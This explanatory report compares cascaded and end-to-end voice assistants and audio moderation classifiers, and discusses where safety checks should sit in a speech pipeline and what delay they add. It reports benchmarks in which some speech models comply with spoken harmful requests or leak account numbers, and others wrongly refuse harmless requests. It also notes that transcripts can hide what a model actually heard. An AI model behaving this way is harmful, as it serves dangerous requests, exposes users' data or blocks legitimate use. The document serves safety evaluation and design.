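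Some judges had higher sensitivity with faulty transcripts than with correct ones. MiniCPM-o's sensitivity on text rose from −0.127 to 0.226 when Whisper-Large's transcripts replaced the correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni with both inputs, it rose from 0.090 with correct text to 0.127 with Whisper-Large and 0.143 with Whisper-Base. Gemini's sensitivity on text fell from 0.080 to 0.015 with Whisper-Large and −0.009 with Whisper-Base. Recognition errors are unlikely to make a threat clearer, so the rises probably reflect changes in how a judge uses its scale. A developer cannot assume that the recogniser with the lowest word error rate will work best with a particular judge.

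Audio was more useful for grading severity. When Ivry and Watanabe gave the judges both audio and transcripts instead of transcripts alone, the share of severity levels in the right order rose from about 54% to 71% for hate and from 61% to 76% for deception.

The researchers reversed the recordings in 160-millisecond pieces to test whether the judges were using the voice itself. This makes the words unintelligible but preserves the general pattern of timing and loudness. Some of the audio's effect on the scores remained, so the judges do respond to the voice, but this did not consistently improve their verdicts. This matches Billa's finding that speech models retain information about tone but fail to use it, which Billa attributes to their training rather than their design.

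Changing the prompt also shifted a judge's sensitivity by up to 0.4, more than twice the loss from Whisper's errors. The text-only judge's sensitivity differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last, so judging each turn separately may give steadier results.

All the conversations were in English, and both the words and the voices were synthetic. Synthetic speech has fewer hesitations, interruptions and unfamiliar accents than real speech, which makes it easier to transcribe. It also conveys emotion less naturally. Real recordings would probably produce more recognition errors, but they might also give an audio judge more emotional cues.

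### Real recordings from a video platform

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), who work at TikTok, compared audio and transcripts in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*. They used about 163,000 samples from real posts and live streams in more than 100 languages. At least three people labelled each sample. Violations appeared in 12% of samples in the sexual content set and 8% in the violence set.

Both systems received the same information about the post, along with the transcript for the transcript system and the recording for the audio system. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises the trade-off between precision and detection rate over all thresholds. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of violations in the data, here 0.12 and 0.08.

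| Input | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the main model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The best audio system clearly outperformed transcript-based moderation on sexual content, but for violence the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Replacing the transcript with audio while keeping the main model frozen accounted for less than half of the gain on sexual content and almost none of the gain on violence. The rest came with the additional training. Ye and colleagues note that the test cannot separate the value of tone and background sound from the benefit of avoiding transcription errors.

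In a comparison of two versions of an audio model, the one that transcribed speech more accurately was worse at moderation. Ye and colleagues trained the two versions differently with an equal budget. The version trained more on transcription had an error rate of 20.3% on a multilingual speech test, and its moderation scores were 0.459 for sexual content and 0.517 for violence. The version trained more on questions about audio had a higher error rate, 29.9%, but scored 0.565 for sexual content and 0.580 for violence.

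### Harm in the tone of voice

"You're a genius" can be praise or mockery, and the transcript is the same either way. For *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) had native Mandarin speakers label 52,062 short clips and say whether any harm came from specific words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone. The researchers then trained classifiers on different inputs.

| Input | F1 |
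|---|---|
| Emotion features only | 48.0 |
| Audio (SONAR encoder) | 54.0 |
| Transcript (SONAR encoder) | 57.5 |
| Audio (XLS-R encoder) | 60.9 |
| Transcript and emotion features | 62.5 |
| Transcript, XLS-R audio and emotion features | 64.2 |

Combining audio and transcripts worked best. Audio alone beat the transcript alone with some audio encoders but not with others. When the harm lay in specific words, all the classifiers performed about equally well. The combination helped most with angry and sarcastic tones. The transcript classifier scored highest on threatening tones, but the dataset had only about 560 such clips, compared with almost 8,000 in which the harm lay in specific words.

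Threatening tones may be rare in the dataset partly because of how Luo and colleagues built it. They transcribed 770,000 clips, ran a text classifier on the transcripts, and kept only the clips with a high toxicity score, plus about 600 that matched a list of sexual terms. This would have removed most clips with innocent words and a cruel tone before anyone listened to them. Like the MuTox comparison, this one probably underestimates what audio can add.

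*Beyond Content* (2026) describes a newer detector, ToxiAlert, that labels harm as coming from the words, the voice or both. Such a label would give a reviewer a reason to listen to a clip whose transcript looks harmless.

### A sound detector alongside a transcript filter

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses separate models for sounds and words instead of a single judge for both. One model scores the audio directly for a child's voice, public figures' voices, and sounds such as gunfire or screams. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a text filter scores the transcript for harms such as fraud or sexual content.

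Written rules combine the scores. A rule might block a clip if the score for a child's voice and the score for sexual content both reach 0.5. Developers can change such a rule without retraining either model, and a reviewer can see which scores triggered it. Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. The system was right on 87% of the researchers' own test clips with all thresholds at 0.5, but on only 36% with them at 0.1 and 40% with them at 0.9.

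AudioGuard was right on 83.2% of the clips in the speech part of the test, compared with 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both the type of content and the kind of speaker, including the names of celebrities. When Kang and colleagues scored only whether the content was safe, AudioGuard's text filter scored 93.6% and Gemini 93.4%. Gemini also scored 35.7% on the speaker and sound part alone, so the large gap comes from recognising voices, and the transcript was sufficient for judging the words.

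On clips without speech, where a transcript filter has no words to check, AudioGuard scored 87.6% and Gemini scored 74.9%. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini took 3.2, although Gemini's time included sending the clip over the internet.

Part of the text filter's accuracy came from training on faulty transcripts. Kang and colleagues had software read training texts aloud, transcribed the speech with a recogniser, and trained the filter on the transcripts, errors included. This raised its average accuracy on speech from 91.7% to 94.8%, which removes more than a third of its mistakes. The method needs no new human labels, but the filter can only learn to cope with the errors the recogniser makes on synthetic speech.

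The speech in this test was largely synthetic too. When generating unsafe clips, the researchers kept only those that ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag, so the scores don't show how well AudioGuard would do on everyday speech.

### Roblox's voice classifier

Roblox's classifier is a well-documented example of audio moderation in use. It takes clips of up to 15 seconds, and the company has published three versions since 2024. But Roblox trained it mostly on labels that a cascade produced.

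Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that the company had almost no labelled recordings when it started. It therefore built a labelling pipeline:

1. Software splits the audio wherever it detects silence between sentences.
2. An open-source recogniser transcribes each piece.
3. Roblox's existing text filter, which combines a language model with fixed rules, labels the transcript.

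The audio model then learned to predict the pipeline's labels from the sound. Roblox did not use the pipeline for moderation because transcribing every conversation would have been too slow and expensive. The company says the audio model is equally accurate, but gives no accuracy figures for the pipeline.

Roblox trained the first version on 2,374 hours of English audio with these automatic labels. It reported an average precision of 94.5% on a test in which 57% of the clips were violations. In *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*, Roblox reported that the same version detected only 30.9% of English violations at a false-alarm rate of 1% on data closer to ordinary voice chat.

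The second version followed in 2025 and covered eight languages, and the third followed in June 2026 and covered 30. The table gives the detection rate and precision that Roblox reported for these two versions at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Language | Version 2: detected | Version 2: precision | Version 3: detected | Version 3: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
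| German | 74.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| French | 69.8% | 70.3% | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 63.2% | 76.1% | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Korean | 64.6% | 78.0% | 59.4% | 75.1% |
| Portuguese | 58.0% | 85.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Italian | 52.4% | 86.6% | 49.9% | 77.3% |
| Japanese | 57.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Polish | – | – | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Thai | – | – | 69.6% | 92.7% |
| Tagalog | – | – | 67.5% | 91.4% |
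| Chinese | – | – | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| Russian | – | – | 37.7% | 88.8% |
| Turkish | – | – | 32.9% | 60.8% |
| Arabic | – | – | 30.2% | 79.5% |
| Greek | – | – | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| Czech | – | – | 29.5% | 67.1% |

The newest version detects fewer than 40% of violations in 12 of its 30 languages. Its reported detection rate is lower than before in seven of the eight languages that both versions cover. The test sets and the types of abuse may have changed between versions, so this does not prove that the model got worse. Roblox reports a 14% relative increase in the detection rate across the eight shared languages, weighted by how much people speak each one on the platform. But if most users speak English, this average could rise even if detection in other languages fell.

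Precision is even harder to compare between languages because it depends on the share of test clips that contain abuse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Polish figures imply that about 20% of the Polish test clips contained abuse, compared with about 3% of the English ones. If the Polish share had been as low as the English one, precision would have been about 71% instead of 94.9%.

Roblox says that abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half in the United States after it introduced the first version of the classifier and began notifying users about violations. The company shipped more than 40 safety improvements in 2024, so the classifier may not account for the whole drop.

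### How an audio model inherits a cascade's mistakes

An audio moderation model can inherit speech recognition errors if a text filter labels its training clips from transcripts. For example, if the recogniser writes "bill" for "kill" in a threat, the filter labels the clip harmless, and the audio model learns to associate the sound of that threat with harmless speech. The trained model may still repeat the recogniser's mistake, even though it moderates conversations without a transcript.

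Random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. Let η be the true probability that a clip with a certain sound is harmful. As before, m is the share of harmful clips that the pipeline labels harmless, and g is the share of harmless clips that it labels harmful. The probability that such a clip gets a harmful label is:

q = (1 − m)η + g(1 − η) = g + (1 − m − g)η

A model that learns the labels perfectly will output q instead of η. If m and g are the same for all clips (and add up to less than 1), q rises whenever η does, so the model still ranks clips correctly and the developer only has to adjust the threshold.

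If m varies, the ranking is no longer reliable. Suppose two clips each have a 50% chance of being harmful, and g is 1%. In the first clip, the recogniser handles the speaker's accent well, so m is 5% and q is 0.48. In the second, it handles the accent badly, so m is 30% and q is about 0.36. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the first clip and not the second. The audio model can detect the accent, so it can learn to give lower scores to threats spoken in the second accent.

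When harm lies only in the tone, the pipeline will miss nearly all of it because the transcripts look harmless. In this extreme case, with m close to 100%, q stays near g however cruel the voice sounds, so more data with the same kind of labels would not help.

Roblox acknowledges that transcript labels cannot fully capture the nuances of voice chat. It trained the second version of its model on more than 100,000 hours of machine-labelled speech, then refined it with recordings that people had labelled. English detection rose from 30.9% to 59.1%, but the human labels may explain only part of the rise because the model also had a new design and far more data. The third version used 250,000 hours of speech with machine labels and 29,000 hours with human labels.

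Human labels correct these mistakes only if people listen to the clips that the pipeline got wrong. If a developer uses transcripts to choose which clips people label, as MuTox and ToxicTone did, those people will never hear most of the harm conveyed by tone of voice. Random samples would include some of it but would be mostly harmless talk. User reports are a richer source because the person who complains has heard the voice.

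## Are end-to-end voice assistants safer than cascades?

In most published comparisons, cascades refuse harmful spoken requests at least as often as end-to-end assistants, although the best end-to-end models now refuse nearly all plainly harmful ones. End-to-end models can detect a child's voice or slurred speech, which a plain transcript omits, but they usually don't use these cues when answering.

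### The case for each design

Like an audio classifier, an end-to-end model does not have to choose one interpretation of an unclear word before it answers, and it can use the speaker's tone and background sounds. If it handles the caller's language, it also needs no translation stage.

A cascade gives its language model text, the kind of input most safety training uses. An end-to-end model depends on that training carrying over to sound. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found signs that it can in one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, whose refusals of spoken requests depended partly on a pattern of activity inherited from its text model. But developers often train audio models further, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that this can weaken their safety even when the training data is harmless.

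In a cascade, a developer can also read the exact text that the language model received. End-to-end systems may produce a transcript too, but the answer may not depend on it. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an NVIDIA assistant in which a separate branch writes the transcript and the language model never receives it, so the transcript could contain "bill" when the model had answered a question about "kill".

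### Harmful requests spoken aloud

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the two designs. Software read 520 harmful instructions aloud, and the researchers counted the replies that contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot". Most of the assistants also received the instructions as text.

| Assistant | Design | Refused as text | Refused as speech |
|---|---|---|---|
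| Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | cascade | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | cascade | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | end-to-end | – | 98.7% |
| DiVA | end-to-end | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | end-to-end | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mini-Omni2 | end-to-end | 92.9% | 57.5% |
| Moshi | end-to-end | – | 44.2% |
| Mini-Omni | end-to-end | 86.4% | 37.1% |
| VITA | end-to-end | 95.2% | 26.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | end-to-end | 98.5% | 11.4% |

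LLaMA-Omni uses the same language model as the first cascade and an audio encoder from Whisper. Its safety training still worked on text, but speech rarely triggered it. Some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been confused rather than harmful, since the model did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions. DiVA did no better on those questions, yet it refused 98.3% of the harmful instructions.

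The two cascades also outperformed the open end-to-end models on the benchmark as a whole. They scored 79 and 87 out of 100, while the open models scored at most 56. GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.

Those models date from 2024, and many newer ones do much better. On the same part of VoiceBench, *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* reports refusal rates of 100% for its own model, 98.9% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, which also takes audio directly, and 99.0% for a cascade called DuplexCascade. But PersonaPlex, another recent end-to-end model, had a refusal rate of only 8.1%.

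The gap was wider for requests to take action. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) asked assistants in English and six Indian languages to use software tools for fraud, harassment and other harms.

| Assistant | Design | Refused, English | Refused, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | cascade | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | cascade | 56.0% | 46.5% |
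| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | cascade | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| KimiAudio 7B | end-to-end | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | end-to-end | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | end-to-end | 7.5% | 15.3% |

The design may not explain the whole gap, because the cascades had different and mostly larger language models. The results also depended heavily on an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which every assistant received. When Jain and colleagues removed it, the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama cascades fell to about a quarter. An assistant that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. Qwen2.5-Omni formatted fewer than 2% of its tool calls correctly on ordinary English tasks.

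*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared speech with text in English and Chinese, using eight versions of newer speech models. The models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest refusal rate for English text, 82.5%, but refused 92.1% of the requests in clear speech.

Secrets such as account numbers were an exception. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed 23.9% of them in text and 77.7% in clear speech when asked to repeat, format or save them. Good results on violent or criminal requests therefore do not show that every safeguard carries over to speech.

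Voice assistants without a translation stage can still be less safe in some languages than in others. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on harmful and stereotyped statements that volunteers recorded in five European languages, and on written versions paired with silence or noise. The models gave unsafe answers in 5.1% of cases in English and 10.0% in the other languages. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

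### Harmless words from a child or a slurred voice

A cascade that passes on only the words cannot respond differently to a child and an adult who both ask how to drill holes in a wall, because the transcripts are the same. Wang and colleagues tested whether end-to-end models respond to such differences, using requests that would be safe from a sober adult in a quiet room. They reminded every model that the voice and background might matter, so performance without the reminder could be worse. GPT-4o-Audio still gave a direct answer every time the speaker was a child.

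An assistant can fail in this way because it does not detect the cue, know what the cue calls for, or act on it. To separate these causes, the researchers asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also tested some models with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child". The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro. An answer counted as taking the cue into account only if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user or declined.

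| Cue | Recognised when asked | Taken into account when heard | Taken into account when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Angry speaker | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini usually recognised a child's voice and usually responded well to a written cue that the speaker was a child, but it often failed to act on the voice alone. The gap between recognising the voice and acting on it was larger in Qwen3-Omni, which recognised a child speaking in 90.0% of recordings but took this into account in 0.5% of its answers. For anger, even a written cue prompted a careful answer from Gemini in only a third of cases.

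These figures suggest that a cascade could be improved by adding a separate component that identifies children's voices and labels the transcript. If this component identified them as well as Gemini does, and the two success rates were independent, Gemini would respond appropriately to about 71% of the children's requests (0.831 × 0.85), compared with 39.5% from the audio alone. It would also treat some adults as children. This is an estimate, because Wang and colleagues did not test any cascades.

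Background sound can also show that harmful-sounding words are harmless, as when somebody talks about shooting an opponent during a video game. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built such recordings from synthetic speech and background sounds. Twelve audio models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of them. A cascade that passes only a transcript to the language model would probably do badly too, because human raters judged 92% of a sample of the spoken requests harmful without the background sound.

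Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate of wrong refusals and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the highest. Yet judging from the study's combined scores, both models refused about 83% of the requests without background sound, so adding the background changed Qwen2-Audio's answers far more. The model may have understood the setting, or the noise may have made the words harder to recognise.

### Speech models that form their own transcript

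Billa found that some end-to-end models form something like a transcript internally, so they can make the same mistakes as a cascade. Billa compared systems that used the same language model, so that differences between language models would not be mistaken for differences in how the systems process audio. On commonsense questions, for example, agreement between the speech model Ultravox and a cascade rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the two shared a language model.

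The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two systems give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two systems agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions and chance agreement is 50%, κ is 0.8.

| Task | Ultravox and its matching cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its matching cascade |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
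| Positive or negative text | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaved much like its cascade when the words alone were enough to determine the answer. Qwen2-Audio often gave different answers from its cascade, but not better ones. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio was right 52.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

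Access to the voice did not help the open models with emotion either. The strongest cascade, which had only a transcript, identified 51.8% of emotions correctly, compared with 30.2% to 43.6% for the three open end-to-end models. Ultravox retained information about pitch and loudness, but removing that information lowered its emotion accuracy by only 3.1 points.

Background chatter hurt the end-to-end models more than the strongest cascade, enough to reverse one ranking. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash led that cascade by 2.0 points in clear speech but trailed it by 5.6 points in the loudest chatter.

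Billa tested ordinary tasks, not refusals of harmful requests. If the pattern extends to harmful speech, a model like Ultravox would misinterpret many of the same threats as its matching cascade, and the developer would have no transcript showing what the model had understood.

### Household commands in noise

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* tested commands to home assistants and found that end-to-end models did better than cascades in noise. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, both trained on the same written examples. The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter versions in clear speech and with chatter as loud as the speaker.

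| Task | End-to-end, clear | Cascade, clear | End-to-end, chatter | Cascade, chatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what the user wants | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Extract details such as dates (F1) | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Produce the exact function call | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

In one noisy recording, the user said "Turn off the screen brightness". The cascade's recogniser transcribed this as "turn off this room privately", and the system switched off privacy mode. The end-to-end model chose the right action, but it changed a request for rap music into one for rock, although the recogniser had transcribed "rap" correctly. With the 3-billion-parameter models, neither design was consistently better at extracting details.

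Billa also used Whisper large-v3 and background chatter, so the recogniser does not explain why the two studies disagree. The parsing study, which covered only one model family, used a different speech model and trained it for the task. Either difference could explain the disagreement. A developer therefore cannot assume that either design is generally safer in noise. When a user mentions a drug name or a dose, getting that detail exactly right may matter more than understanding the general intent.

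### When the recording contains no answer

An assistant can also do harm by inventing an answer to an innocent question, such as a dose that the recording never mentions. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-7B on written questions about recorded passages, some of which did not contain the answer. They gave both systems the option of declining to answer.

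With synthetic speech, the cascade looked far safer. It invented answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% for Qwen2-Audio. In a second test with human readers, the rates were 67.7% for the cascade and 69.8% for Qwen2-Audio. But the second test also used different questions, so the researchers gave both systems the same 126 unanswerable questions with a synthetic and a human reading of each passage.

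| System | Invented answers, synthetic voice | Invented answers, human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 11.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.6% | 72.2% |

The change for Qwen2-Audio was not statistically significant. Nesterenko and colleagues traced the cascade's collapse to speech recognition errors on the human recordings, such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario".

Tests with synthetic voices can therefore make cascades look safer than they are. The harmful requests in VoiceBench and VoiceAgentBench were all synthetic, so the cascades' lead might shrink with human speakers. VoxSafeBench also relied mainly on synthetic speech, but when Wang and colleagues repeated four of its safety and privacy tests with human voices, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. VoxSafeBench tested only end-to-end models, so this small change is consistent with the result for Qwen2-Audio.

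Asking the same question several times would seldom expose an invented answer, because Qwen2-Audio either answered all ten times or declined all ten times on 92% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used the model's internal state before it replied was better at predicting which of these questions it would answer anyway, with an AUC of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Developers who rent a commercial model usually can't run this check because they lack access to the model's internals.

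### What each design removes, keeps or hides

None of these studies used harmful requests spoken by real people to compare a speech model with a cascade built on the same language model. The table therefore compares types of failure, not how often they occur.

| Failure | Cascade | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training works on text but not on speech | Removes it, because the language model receives text | Keeps it in some models |
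| A word is misheard | Keeps it, but leaves a transcript to compare with the audio | May reduce it or keep it, and can hide it |
| Translation changes the request | Keeps it | Removes the separate stage, but can still be less safe outside English |
| The risk lies in the voice or setting | Hides it from the language model unless another component adds a label | Removes part of it |
| The assistant invents an answer | Keeps it | Keeps it |

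Failures are harder to investigate in an end-to-end model than in a cascade. If a cascade answers a dangerous question, an engineer can compare the recording with the transcript to find out whether the recogniser or the language model was at fault. With an end-to-end model, the engineer can replay the recording and ask the model to describe it. But Qwen3-Omni could correctly identify a child's voice when asked and still fail to account for it when answering, so the model's description may not explain its original reply.

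## Where should the safety checks sit?

A voice pipeline probably needs at least three checks: one on what the caller said in the original language, one on the reply in the language the caller will hear, and a confirmation before any action that is hard to undo. A filter on the intermediate English text can supplement these checks but not replace them, because that text may already contain recognition and translation errors. Researchers have mostly tested these positions separately, so the case for combining them rests partly on reasoning about how the errors arise.

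### Seven possible positions

The table shows the path of a request through a cascade that translates into English. The delays are rough because they come from different systems and hardware. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious speech, reports 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription with a small version of Whisper and another 50 to 100 for a text filter. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks replies sentence by sentence and takes 36 milliseconds per call. The audio models that Kang and colleagues used as judges took between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds per clip.

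| Position | What the check works on | Earlier errors that can mislead it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Words, voice and background sound | Faulty noise removal | 0.8 to 3.2 seconds for a large audio model, partly hidden if recognition runs at the same time |
| Transcript | The caller's words in the original language | Recognition | 50 to 100 milliseconds |
| English translation | A translated version of those words | Recognition and translation | 50 to 100 milliseconds, after translation |
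| The language model's own refusal | The same text, plus the conversation so far | Recognition and translation | None |
| English answer | What the model has written | Errors that led it to answer the wrong question | About 36 milliseconds per sentence |
| Answer translated back | The text that the caller will hear | The same, but not errors in translating the answer | One more text check per sentence |
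| Final speech or action | The sound itself, or details such as an amount and a recipient | Errors in transcribing the speech again | A quarter to a third of a second for speech, several seconds for a confirmation |

An audio check runs before the recogniser can replace any words with wrong ones, but it can still repeat the recogniser's mistakes if its developers trained it on labels from transcripts, as Roblox mostly did.

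A safety check on the transcript runs before translation, which might soften slang and insults. But some recognition errors produce ordinary text that no filter would flag. In an example from *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, the caller says "transfer 1000" but the recogniser writes "transfer 100", and only the caller can tell that this is wrong.

Checking the English translation makes sense when the English filter is much better than any filter for the original language. The language model can also refuse requests itself, which takes no extra time, but it relies on the same translation. If the translation adds a threat that the speaker didn't make, either the filter or the model may reject the request.

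A check on the answer depends less on the accuracy of the earlier stages, since instructions for making a weapon are harmful however the question was transcribed. But it cannot detect a harmless answer to the wrong question. Suppose a caller says "I don't want to wake up" and the recogniser writes "I don't want to make up". The assistant gives advice about ending a quarrel, and an output filter lets it through.

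Only the last two positions can catch an error in translating the reply. If the English answer is "Do not mix bleach and vinegar" and the translator drops the "not", an English filter will miss the error because it checked the answer before translation. A check after translation must work in the caller's language.

The words a system speaks don't all come from its language model. *Ottilie* (2026), a paper on a virtual presenter for live shopping streams, describes an output filter that also covers stock phrases, viewers' names and chat messages that the presenter reads aloud. The audio can also differ from the text of the reply. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes GPT-Realtime-2 speaking nonsense two or three times in about two weeks of testing, while the transcript showed a normal answer. This is a single account, but a filter that checked only the transcript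 could not have caught the fault.

People can also exploit these gaps deliberately, by choosing words or sounds that one stage will misinterpret.

### Where companies put their checks

In 2024, ChatGPT's voice feature ran on GPT-4o, which took in audio directly, but its main content filter still worked on text. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's, ran its existing moderation model over the transcripts, and blocked the output for certain serious categories (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Erotic or violent language in the user's transcript was enough to block the reply. Even in this end-to-end system, recognition errors could therefore still add harmful content to a transcript (harm gain) or remove it (harm loss).

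A second classifier checked the audio, comparing the model's voice with the approved one during the reply and blocking the output if they differed. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. According to the card, the system might disconnect non-English conversations more often than necessary.

OpenAI also tested whether the model's own refusals carried over from text to speech by having software read its existing safety tests aloud. For avoiding unsafe answers, the model scored 0.95 on text and 0.93 on audio. For avoiding unnecessary refusals, it scored 0.81 on text and 0.82 on audio.

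OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both inputs and outputs during the conversation. When a check detects possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The card does not give detection or false-alarm rates for these checks or specify whether they work on audio or transcripts. OpenAI's engineers have written that parts of the safety infrastructure depend on written turns, so at least some of the checks probably use text. Testers OpenAI recruited to provoke unsafe answers used the models without these checks, so their results concern the models' training.

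The card reports how safely the models answered difficult requests. Some came from recordings that users had agreed to share. Software wrote the rest based on OpenAI's safety policies and converted them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, and higher scores are better.

| Category | Real users: Advanced Voice | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
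|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 improved in every category on synthetic requests, but on real ones it did no better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that the older models had not handled well, which favours the new model. It warns that the scores do not reflect ordinary use. According to the card, OpenAI transcribed these recordings before generating the replies, but it is unclear whether GPT-Live-1 received only the transcripts. If it did, the test left out tone of voice and any mishearing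 by the model.

For developers who use its voice models, OpenAI runs classifiers over live sessions and can halt a conversation. Developers can add their own checks.

Amazon's 2025 technical report on Nova Sonic, an end-to-end voice model, describes moderating inputs and outputs, and safety tests that cover a reply's tone as well as its words. But AWS's page for the next version, *Nova 2 Sonic*, lists two safety features of Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock as unsupported: abuse detection and Guardrails, a configurable filter. A developer who switches from a text model to this one may therefore have to replace a filter that the old product relied on.

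Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that the Azure OpenAI filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper. In a cascade built on that service, the first check happens when the transcript reaches a language model. The page also warns that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the response data. A voice product that does not check for this message will treat an unfiltered reply as safe.

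### Speech that plays before a check finishes

Voice assistants usually start answering within a second or so. Amazon's December 2025 report on its Nova 2 models gives the median time from the end of a question to the first sound of the reply as 0.63 seconds for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 1.39 for Nova 2 Sonic. Cascades keep the wait short by speaking before the reply is complete. Liu and colleagues' system can split a long reply into clauses and play the first while it synthesises the next.

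If the pipeline speaks a sentence before a filter has checked it, the caller may hear something harmful. Microsoft's *Content streaming* advises developers who use delayed checks to remove offending text from the screen afterwards, but speech cannot be removed once the caller has heard it.

The check on the caller's words can also come too late. In OpenAI's voice sessions, a separate recogniser writes the transcript while the voice model processes the audio. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript may arrive after the reply has started. Developers can switch off automatic replies and check each transcript first, but callers then wait for transcription on every turn.

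*SentGuard* gives formulas for the delay from checking a reply. Let N be the number of tokens (words or parts of words), v the number of tokens the model writes per second, M the number of chunks and D the time per check. The time until the whole reply is ready is:

Check the finished reply: N/v + D

Pause after each chunk: N/v + MD

Check each chunk while writing the next: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv))

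Δ is the extra wait when a check takes longer than writing the next chunk. The average reply in the paper's test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If the model writes 50 tokens per second (an assumed speed), the results are:

| Method | First chunk ready | Whole reply ready |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished reply | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| Pause after each chunk | 0.24 seconds | 3.78 seconds |
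| Check each chunk while writing the next | 0.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

With a filter this fast, a system can hold back each chunk until it passes the check, and the caller will barely notice the delay. A slower filter may not keep up. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this as the time per check divided by the time per token. If this ratio is below 1, each check finishes before the next token arrives. In the example, a token takes 20 milliseconds and a check takes 36, so the ratio is 1.8. The filter is too slow to check every token, but it can easily run once every ten tokens.

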